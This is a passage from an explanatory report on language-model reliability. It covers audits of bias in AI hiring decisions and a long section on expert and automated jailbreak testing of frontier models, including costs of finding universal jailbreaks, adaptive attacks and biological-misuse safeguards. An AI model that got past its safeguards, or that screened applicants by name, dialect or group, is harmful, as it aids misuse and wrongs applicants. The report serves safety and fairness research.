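The gap is roughly as large as simple arithmetic would predict. If a model has a 97% chance of being right on each try, and the tries are independent, it would get five in a row right 86% of the time. So an error rate that looks negligible in a benchmark can become noticeable to someone who asks similar questions every day. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

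Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting the objects in a picture, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Few of these mistakes resemble the made-up birthdays and dissertation titles that the theorems explain. A model that misreads an image may not be missing a fact, so training it to say "I don't know" about obscure subjects would probably not help. Extra reasoning often improves answers about text, but it helped far less with images.

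## Hiring experiments and other tests for bias

Nobody can look up whether a particular applicant deserved an interview, so researchers test for bias by comparing how a model treats people who differ only in the group they seem to belong to. In a 2026 comparison of fourteen models, the oldest favoured White candidates, while the newer ones slightly favoured Black candidates or had no clear preference. Results are less reassuring in tests that use subtler signs of group membership or let a model learn from its own decisions.

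### How a paired audit works

Economists developed the paired audit to study human employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points within employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the same method to language models.

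An experimenter makes two copies of a résumé from an office assistant with a college degree and four years of experience. The copies are identical except for the name at the top, which is "Emily Baker" on one and "Lakisha Jones" on the other. The model reads each copy in a separate conversation, with the same job advertisement and instructions, and answers yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. If it accepts Emily and rejects Lakisha, qualifications can't be the reason. Chance could be, but Gao and colleagues made this unlikely by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero.

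A single pair can show that a name mattered, but it can't show that race did. A name may also suggest someone's income, education or citizenship, and a model can react to one particular name for no identifiable reason. The experimenter therefore uses many names and many jobs. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and n the total number of pairs, then

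gap = (b − c)/n

Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer don't affect the gap between the groups. If race makes no difference, the remaining pairs should favour the White candidate about as often as the other candidate. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the White candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and the other candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

### The gap across fourteen models

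Gao and colleagues used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of profiles for each. They ran a similar test for gender on thirteen of the fourteen models. The table shows seven of the fourteen, and its last column gives the share of Black–White pairs in which the two names led to different decisions, in either direction.

| Model | Released | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Pairs with different decisions |
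|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 2.1 for White | 1.9 for men | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | none clear | 5.8 for women | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 0.6 for Black | 1.9 for women | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 3.0 for Black | 0.8 for women | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 1.0 for Black | 2.1 for women | 9.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 1.6 for Black | 0.7 for women | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | none clear | none clear | 7.4% |

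None of the thirteen later models clearly favoured White candidates. Nine favoured Black candidates, although two of those gaps were small enough to be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Ten of the twelve later models in the gender test favoured women.

GPT-5.4 mini comes close to satisfying group fairness but fails individual fairness. It looks like the fairest model in the table because it had no clear gap on either measure, but in about one pair in fourteen it accepted one candidate and rejected an otherwise identical one with a different name. These decisions went against White and Black candidates about equally often. Some of the differences may be leftover randomness, but a rejected applicant would still have reason to complain.

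The evidence for the reversal comes from a single model from 2023. Most of the other models are small or cheap versions, and Gao and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, so the results provide little evidence of how the strongest models behave when they can reason before deciding. There is also an unexplained gap between the tests for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b, which accepted 13% of profiles in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was the same.

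Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap was larger than the 1.6 points found among human employers. But the model accepted 91% of the profiles it saw, so White-named candidates got only about 2% more acceptances than Black-named ones. In the 2004 experiment, where few applicants heard back, White-named applicants got 50% more callbacks. An employer with hundreds of applicants for one job would need a much stricter screener than any of these, and a model's bias may change when places are scarce, as Karvonen and Marks found.

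### What post-training changes

If newer models favour groups that human employers have disfavoured, their training text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tests the effect of post-training directly by comparing ten assistants with their base models. The full study covers 29 models and 177 occupations. Its candidate profiles state race, gender or disability explicitly instead of implying it through a name.

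The assistants selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In earlier experiments with human employers, Black candidates received 32% fewer positive responses and disabled candidates 41% fewer, while women received 4% more. Compared with those employers, the assistants showed the opposite racial bias, a stronger bias towards women and a much weaker bias against disabled candidates.

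The base models had much smaller biases, but they also hardly responded to qualifications, so they would be little use for choosing candidates. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396% and the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, while increasing the weight of each qualification by 235% to 352%. The effects of race and gender therefore grew only somewhat faster than the effects of skill and experience. The penalty for disability grew more slowly than all of these, by 152%.

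Wang, Shen and Thaler suggest that the post-training data explains why disability is the exception. They examined the safety-related part of this data for Olmo 3, whose developers publish all their training material. Text arguing for a group's equal standing was 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. This is only a correlation within one family of models, but it fits the idea that post-training corrects the prejudices its designers thought about and leaves others in place.

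Companies that post-train their models in similar ways could also end up with similar biases. Human employers vary, so an applicant whom one rejects unfairly can try another. A gap of one or two percentage points at a single employer matters more if the same people lose out everywhere. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared hiring biases in models from ten providers and estimated how often an applicant would be rejected by every firm. This rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

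### Why studies disagree

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men in Gao and colleagues' experiment but women in an earlier one. Jiafu An and colleagues, who describe the earlier experiment in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), created about 361,000 fictitious résumés with random qualifications and asked five models to score each one from 0 to 100. All five scored women higher than otherwise identical men. Even audits of the same version can conflict. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé studies of the same release of ChatGPT 3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found none.

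One reason for such conflicts is that race and gender can interact. Compared with White men, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black women 0.38 points more, White women 0.22 more and Black men 0.30 less. Averaged over both sexes, the racial gap is less than a tenth of a point, so a study that reported only this average would miss the penalty for Black men. That penalty is small, but if an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, it would lower Black men's chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points. Wang, Shen and Thaler found no significant interactions of this kind in the models they tested.

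Measured bias also depends on the task. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better. He then swapped the names and asked again. The models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favoured women. When the same models rated each CV alone from 1 to 10, the gap almost disappeared and was not statistically significant for any single model.

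These results are compatible. A model can score two equally good CVs 8 each, but if it has to choose between them, it needs some way to break the tie. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) distinguishes tie-breaking rules from real distortions of preference, in which an irrelevant factor makes a model choose the candidate it would otherwise rate lower. A tie-breaking rule would do little harm among applicants of very different quality, but it could decide who gets the job once an employer has narrowed the field to a few similar finalists. The models Rozado tested also picked the first CV in the prompt 63.5% of the time, so position affected the choice about twice as much as gender did.

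Models forced to choose one candidate don't always favour women. In *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), models chose between an equally qualified man and woman for real job advertisements. Depending on the model, they chose the woman between 1.4% and 87.3% of the time.

A model that favours women at one stage of hiring may favour men at another. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) followed 2,484 résumés through several decisions in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They made male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills, but with wording typical of each gender, such as "understanding" for a woman and "technical" for a man. All five models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher on average for the male versions. GPT-4o mini's estimates were $899 higher for men, although it had favoured women for interviews in Gao and colleagues' test.

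The salary gap isn't purely an effect of gender, because the wording differed as well. Keita and colleagues therefore gave both versions of 300 résumés identical descriptions and tested four of the models again. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of the models when they played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they played a senior expert.

Seyyed-Kalantari and Khattak found that test templates that explicitly state a person's group can distort measurements of bias. This is a reason for caution about Wang, Shen and Thaler's results, since a model may behave differently when a profile includes the label "Black" than when it has to infer race from a name.

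### Tests that could not have found bias

A model may pass a bias audit only because it can't tell good candidates from bad ones. Webster (2025) audited eight AI platforms and found that some seemingly unbiased models couldn't assess candidates properly. An audit therefore needs a positive control, a comparison in which a competent model should show a preference, such as one between a strong résumé and a weak one.

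*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) included such a control and confirmed that three current models responded to real differences in quality. The researchers then tried to bring out bias by weakening the candidates, making the prompt more casual and adding the "culture fit" language that employers often use. Racial and gender bias stayed very small. The models preferred candidates who looked more experienced, but most of that preference came from how the researchers had built the résumés. The one open model also reacted to a few explicit signs of minority status. Of these results, this is the strongest evidence that current models treat applicants fairly, because the experiment was designed to provoke bias. But Karvonen and Marks found large gaps in other models after adding a company's description of itself, so the result may not extend to every model and prompt.

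Small samples can also hide real gaps. If about 6% of pairs lead to different decisions, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a test with 500 pairs has a margin of error of about ±2 percentage points on the gap, so it would probably miss a real gap of one point. With 24,024 pairs, the margin is about ±0.3 points. Comparing hiring rates among real applicants is even less precise because their qualifications vary. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) found only imprecise signs of disparity this way. When it compared matched versions of the same applications, it found more clearly that models rated women and minority candidates moderately higher.

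### Dialect and word associations

The hiring audits above mostly rely on names or stated labels, which a model can easily recognise as signs of race or gender. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested a less obvious sign, dialect, in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They adapted a method from linguistics called matched guise, in which people hear recordings in different dialects and judge the speakers. In their version, the prompt doesn't mention race. The model reads tweets with the same meaning in African American English and standard American English, and suggests traits for each author. In African American English, for example, "He be late" means that he is often late.

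*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises the results. The models' descriptions were comparatively positive when a prompt named African Americans, but negative when only the dialect hinted at race. The contrast was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The models also suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of the dialect. Perhaps they mistook the dialect for bad grammar and weren't responding to race, but its speakers would be disadvantaged either way.

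Post-training could make this worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites evidence that reward models, which stand in for human raters during post-training, often prefer standard English to African American English. The dialect also makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training collections. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate matching tweets separately and then together, and found stronger bias when they saw both. Rozado found the same difference between scoring and choosing in gender bias.

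Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues looked for hidden bias in another way, in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their Word Association Test gives a model a list of words and asks it to label each with one of two groups. Suppose the list has ten words about management and ten about housework, and the labels are "Ben" and "Julia". If the model gives Ben eight of the management words and Julia nine of the housework words, its score is

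0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7

A score of 1 means that every pairing follows the stereotype, and random labelling averages 0. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that most of the models Bai and colleagues tested passed direct tests for bias but made stereotyped pairings in this test. When ChatGPT was then asked "could you be wrong?", it identified the bias in its own answer. It could evidently recognise the stereotype, although the question hinted at a mistake.

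Bai and colleagues found stereotypes when models compared two candidates, as well as when they sorted words. The comparison matters because sorting words is very different from rejecting an applicant, and a model may pair Julia with housework only to find some pattern in an otherwise pointless task. Two re-tests gave mixed results. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting models reason before they answer reduces some of these biases but not others. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found no bias in answers to direct questions, but in the word test models usually paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

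### Bias learned from experience

All of these biases could come from training. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2025) describes an experiment in which models such as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 formed biases about groups that don't exist. Yildirim reported on the research in July 2026 in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*.

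The model plays a consultant who fills jobs in an imaginary city. In each of 40 rounds, it is given a vacancy, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide or janitor, and four applicants, one each from the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki groups. It chooses one and is told at once whether the hire succeeded. The goal is to make as many successful hires as possible. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told this. If its first Tufa doctor does well, it tends to hire another Tufa doctor next time, and it never gets evidence that a Weki would have done just as well.

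Wu and colleagues measured the result with a stratification index. They sorted the jobs into four types and calculated the entropy of each group's jobs, a measure of how widely they spread across the types. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a group's jobs in each type, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

In this hiring game, a group's entropy is 2 when its jobs are spread evenly across types and 0 when they are all of one type. The segregation index is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups, so a higher index means more segregation. Fair random hiring scored 0.25, because 40 rounds are too few for a perfectly even spread. Human players scored 0.84, the newest models averaged 1.39 and o3 scored 1.83. Which group got which type of job changed from one game to the next, so the models mostly learned these biases during play rather than in training.

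Hiring another Tufa doctor after a success is understandable, and it does no harm in this game because every group does equally well. But the models kept choosing based on early results even when that led to worse outcomes. In another version, each group had a 90% chance of success in one type of job and lower chances, down to 75%, in the others. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash afterwards which group was best at a job, the models were right 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help.

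The effect also appeared when models assigned refugees to cities (average index 1.13) and conscripts to military camps (1.26). It weakened when the refugees' profiles also gave age and education, and most models then came close to random assignment. Real résumés contain much more than this, so a hiring system would probably segregate applicants less than the models did in the game. To show the effect, a model would also need to remember the outcomes of its earlier decisions, which a tool that screens each application separately doesn't do.

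Other experiments with groups of models suggest that such biases depend on circumstances. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) found that stereotypes can emerge among interacting agents that start without any. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents in two arbitrarily named groups divided points over ten rounds. They favoured their own group by a median of about 6 points when they lost nothing by doing so, but by only about 2 when they could keep points for themselves. They also tended to copy their group's earlier behaviour, and favouritism almost vanished when that behaviour was egalitarian.

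### Whether capability reduces bias

There is some evidence that bias decreases as models become more capable. Newer and larger models do better on BBQ, a widely used set of questions designed to elicit stereotypes. Of the models Gao and colleagues tested, the larger Llama 3.3 70B had no clear racial gap, while Llama 3.1 8B had the largest of any later model. But Rozado found no link between a model's size and its preference for women, and models that reasoned before choosing did no better than the rest.

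The evidence that the bias has changed direction is stronger, at least where a name or label makes the group obvious. It comes from different research teams and from models made by many companies. Capability is probably not the cause. Wang, Shen and Thaler found a preference for women in every assistant they tested, from 3 billion to 235 billion weights, and a much weaker one in the matching base models. A developer who can reverse a bias through post-training may also be able to remove it, and GPT-5.4 mini's results suggest that OpenAI has come close to doing so on average.

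Some bias has also moved into behavior that direct questions don't test. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) gave models characters of different genders, races and political views to play, and found that more advanced models showed less bias when asked directly but larger differences in how their characters acted. Wu and colleagues found that models with better BBQ scores segregated the imaginary groups more, and that Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku's hiring was therefore about as even as random assignment, either because it was fair or because it learned very little from its results. If it learned little, the new bias could be a by-product of a useful ability to learn from results.

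Greater capability can therefore worsen one kind of bias while post-training corrects another. But the evidence for hidden bias is older and comes mostly from artificial tasks, so it supports a general trend less strongly than the hiring audits support a change in the direction of bias. A stricter test would give one current model several versions of the same applications, one with the name changed, one with the dialect changed and one with a record of past hires added. A developer could then see whether fixing the bias linked to names affected the other two kinds.

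## Expert attempts to break safeguards

Skilled people who try to break a model's safeguards usually succeed. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which covers two years of testing, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. The best-defended systems had become much harder to break, but basic attacks still worked on others. This difference seems to depend more on a company's work on its defences than on how capable its model is.

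### How an authorised test runs

The testers and the developer first agree on the testers' access. The testers may get only the access a customer has, or the developer may switch off some safeguards so that they can test one layer at a time. The testers also need a set of requests that the developer's rules forbid the model to answer, such as questions about making a biological weapon. They need a limit on hours, attempts or money too, because a search for jailbreaks could continue indefinitely.

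They also have to decide in advance what counts as breaking the system. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the nonprofit FAR.AI, called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. AISI also considers the quality of the answers, and reports that the forbidden information its universal jailbreaks extract is about as accurate as what a similar model with no safeguards would give.

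Jailbreak attempts are hard to grade because a model may agree to help and then write something vague or harmless. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had five AI models from different companies re-grade 6,840 apparent successes against three Claude models. Four of the judges called between 58% and 67% of the answers harmful, but the fifth called only 20% harmful, so a study using one of those four judges alone could have reported about three times as many jailbreaks as a study using only the fifth. Franco counted a jailbreak only when at least four of the five agreed.

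Afterwards the testers tell the developer what they found. FAR.AI, for example, privately sent full transcripts to the companies whose models' safeguards it had broken. Some testing also continues between launches. OpenAI describes AISI's attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse as an ongoing collaboration that isn't tied to any one launch. A published result may therefore describe a weakness that the developer has already fixed.

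### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's best-known figures compare two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For each system, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would extract help with biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, for the second.

The expert testing the first system found and applied a weakness that was already public, while the expert testing the second had to invent a new jailbreak. If the first company had fixed the public weakness a week earlier, breaking its system might have taken hours too. The 40-fold difference is good evidence that the second system's developer had blocked the easy jailbreaks, but it is weak evidence about the next generation because it comes from only two systems.

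Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about AISI's work, compared 5 hours to break safeguards against biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI says such gaps arise because companies build some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, for only one kind of harm, and because developers can block more of a subject with few innocent uses without annoying legitimate users. Coverage can be patchy even within one area, and AISI's testers found that some systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

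Protection is weakest in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Davies estimated that they are 15 times easier to break than closed systems. A user can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any monitoring. The developer can't repair a copy running on someone else's computer.

AISI also checked whether more capable models resist attacks better by comparing their scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with the success rate of attacks that people had devised in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and money that developers invest in them. The figure covers one competition and one measure of capability, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit from capability, though such a benefit would be small compared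 with the differences between companies.

### Tests in 2026

FAR.AI's July 2026 test shows how large those differences are. Timm and colleagues attacked four leading models with the same 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, then with 500 combinations that experts had put together. The last column gives the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search, for an attacker with FAR.AI's tools. The bound for the two strongest models comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

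| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

All four companies have since released newer models, so the ranking may be out of date. The spread is more interesting, because the cost of breaking these competing flagship models, all on sale in the same week, differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

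A new release doesn't always strengthen safeguards in every area, either. The experts found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more.

Despite scoring zero in this test, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still be vulnerable to many attacks. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the share of all such attacks that would work is probably below about 0.3%. But FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a 0.3% success rate would mean about 300,000 working attacks, though many would no doubt be near-copies. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and they say that passing their test doesn't make a model secure.

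Franco used adaptive attacks, in which a second AI model revised its attempts after each refusal. The strongest kind got a harmful answer from Fable 5 on 5.0% of 7,826 requests. This is consistent with FAR.AI's zero, because Franco counted single answers over a much wider range of harms, including misinformation and fraud, while FAR.AI was looking for one technique that would work repeatedly on the most dangerous subjects. Attacks that relied on fixed ways of disguising a request worked on Fable 5 only 0.04% of the time, so a developer who tested only against those would have thought the model almost impossible to jailbreak.

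OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of attacks may explain part of that gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the company built its fixed collection of attacks to beat its earlier models, so low scores for those models are expected. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the collection from an attacking program that it had kept out of training.

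The system card also describes a stricter test, in which the attacker can hold a conversation and try again. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of n attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. This result is better evidence than the refusal rate of how well the model resists determined attackers.

Both of the system card's tests target the model without the classifiers that protect the public product. This may help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's test but resisted everything in FAR.AI's, though the attacks also differed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model with different levels of safeguards. A jailbreak rate for one is therefore weak evidence about the other.

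In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, does similar work. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards of Fable 5 (a later section covers the model's suspension) and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is a company's summary of an agency's opinion, and it can't be compared with AISI's figures in hours or FAR.AI's figures in dollars.

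AILuminate is a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that models scored well on it in normal use, but that every model scored lower under deliberate attack.

### Does size or reasoning time help?

Researchers can separate the effect of capability from other changes between releases by using open models that come in several sizes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights to do simple sorting tasks, such as recognising spam. They then used a program to search for extra text that would make each model give the wrong answer.

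Among models not trained to resist attacks, larger ones were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Training on examples of attacks made a much bigger difference. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models learned from fewer examples, although each round took more computing power.

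Howe and colleagues also found that, at every model size they studied, attacks succeeded more often when attacker and defender both doubled their computing power. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, so a large enough model might eventually take more computing power to attack than to defend. This is an extrapolation from classification tasks, so it applies most directly to classifiers. In a smaller test of chat models that had received safety training, the larger ones refused more reliably under attack.

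*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven small open chat models and found that larger ones tended to be more robust, but with so few models the trend could easily be due to chance. Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against Mistral's model, which has 7 billion weights, compared with 30.8% against a Llama model less than half its size.

Giving a model more time to reason also makes it more capable, without changing the model itself. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic problems with misleading instructions planted in them, more reasoning often brought the attacks' success rate close to zero.

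Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. At the lowest level, a tester needed 11.0 attempts on average to get a forbidden answer. The average was about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. These averages are rough because each rests on only 20 successful attacks, but doubling the number of attempts needed is a real gain for the defender. The model is still far from safe, since a determined person might make 23 attempts in an afternoon.

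Extra reasoning hardly helped against an automated attacker with harmful requests. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues think the grading was partly to blame, because the attacker often arrived at a question that OpenAI's rules arguably allowed, and the grader still counted the answer as harmful. If they are right, the weak point was an unclear rule, which a model can't fix by reasoning more.

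Later work on open models supports this. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, varied the length of reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). One model, Qwen3-8B, refused about 70% of harmful requests however long it reasoned. When the researchers also counted harmful material in the reasoning itself, robustness fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning grew longer, because a model can work through the details of a harmful request before declining it. A developer who shows users the full reasoning may therefore lose some of the protection of the refusal.

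*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes an explanation for the mixed results, which is that reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust, because their training has covered something similar to the attack. On this account, extra reasoning makes safety training more effective but can't replace it.

### Better defenders and better attackers

Greater capability can have three effects, which are easy to confuse and can occur together. A stronger model may follow its safety rules better, which helps the defender. However, an attacker with a stronger model has a better tool, and a successful jailbreak of a stronger model gives the attacker more useful help.

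Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how attacker and target capability together affect jailbreak success. They removed the refusals from 22 open models and had them attack 29 target models, for more than 600 pairings. Attacks worked more often when the attacker scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, and less often when the target did. Success dropped sharply once the target scored higher than its attacker. Four early Llama models were harder to jailbreak than their exam scores predicted, probably because Meta had given them heavy safety training.

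From this, Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human testers will become less effective as models overtake them. This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that capability barely predicts robustness, but the attackers were different. The strongest attacking model in Panfilov's study scored about 62% on the exam, well below the leading commercial targets, while AISI's attacks came from people in a competition. The forecast treats a human as an attacker with an exam score of 89.8%, but skill at jailbreaking may have little to do with exams. In the study's data, attack success correlated more closely with knowledge of subjects such as psychology than with knowledge of science and mathematics. Human attackers can also use the latest models, so their ability isn't fixed.

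Franco's comparison of three Claude models shows why this makes trends over time hard to interpret. On the two kinds of attack that all three faced, the success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for the newer Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest. But Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later and with a newer attacking model, because the old one was no longer the strongest available. The higher rate for Fable 5.1 may reflect weaker safeguards, a better attacker or both. The cause hardly matters to users, since real attackers upgrade too, but without knowing it we can't tell from this comparison whether robustness declines with capability.

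### What a successful jailbreak is worth

Elaborate jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, which used to reassure developers somewhat when a jailbreak worked. In the Anthropic study *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this loss is shrinking as models become more capable. They tested Claude models under 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, most of them about biology. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at full effort, lost 7.7%, and even when jailbroken it scored higher on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

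Multiple-choice questions are only a stand-in for dangerous work, and jailbreaks reduced the models' performance more on questions that needed a lot of reasoning. In a first trial on a longer, multi-step task, jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals by 40% on average. Still, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making answers worse.

The third effect is the clearest. As the unprotected model becomes more useful to a novice, the same jailbreak becomes more dangerous, even if it takes just as long to find. AISI found that people without a scientific background who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

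### What expert hours measure

One successful attack proves that a system was vulnerable on the day of the test, but a failed attempt proves much less, as the 300,000 possible attacks in the FAR.AI example suggest. The theorems discussed earlier don't specify how long a search should take. The hours and dollars spent on an attempt are more informative than whether it succeeded, but their significance depends on who made the attempt and what resources they used.

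AISI's 7 hours is the time a specialist needed to develop the attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar one, but a novice could also copy a leaked attack until the developer blocks it. In that case, it would be more useful to know how long a jailbreak keeps working after someone finds it, which this kind of test doesn't measure.

Better tools also change how much an expert can do in an hour. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Zhu and colleagues tried it on Anthropic's classifiers for three Claude models, using 25 harmful biology requests, and between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got through. The answers were nearly as good as normal ones. If an attacker can leave a program to break a system overnight, the expert time required may be a poor guide to how much money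 the attack costs.

The hours experts need to break a safeguard also don't translate directly into misuse. AISI tests whether a model complies, but warns that compliance alone doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. An attacker also has to avoid being banned while making a long series of suspicious requests, and then do the practical work. However, attackers can switch to a less protected model. Someone who failed with Fable 5 could have tried Grok 4.5 the same day, so protection across the market depends heavily on the capable model with the weakest safeguards.

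Companies still lack a common scale for comparing jailbreaks. Anthropic has published an early draft of a framework for rating their severity, and OpenAI says it is working with others in the industry on a shared rating system.

AISI sees strong safeguards mainly as a way to gain time. The cost of building a model with any given ability has been falling quickly, so someone will eventually offer that ability with little protection. Until then, good safeguards on the most capable systems make it harder to access, which lets governments and others prepare for its wider release.

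## Old findings re-tested on newer models

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, re-ran the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. By September 2026, 22 of the findings had largely disappeared in newer models, and another 17 had weakened. Invented references are among the failures that have mostly disappeared. Other hallucinations, social biases and jailbreaks have weakened but remain.

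### How the re-test works

Owen Queen and James Zou, of Stanford University, chose findings on subjects from jailbreaks and cultural bias to the use of long documents. They repeated each experiment on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. The models were a mixture of large and small, and of open-weight and closed. For each finding, Queen and Zou fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by release date and took the line's value on 30 September 2026. The relative effect compares this value with the original result:

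e = fitted effect in September 2026 / effect in the original paper

An e of 1 means that the effect is as strong as it was, and 0 means that it has gone.

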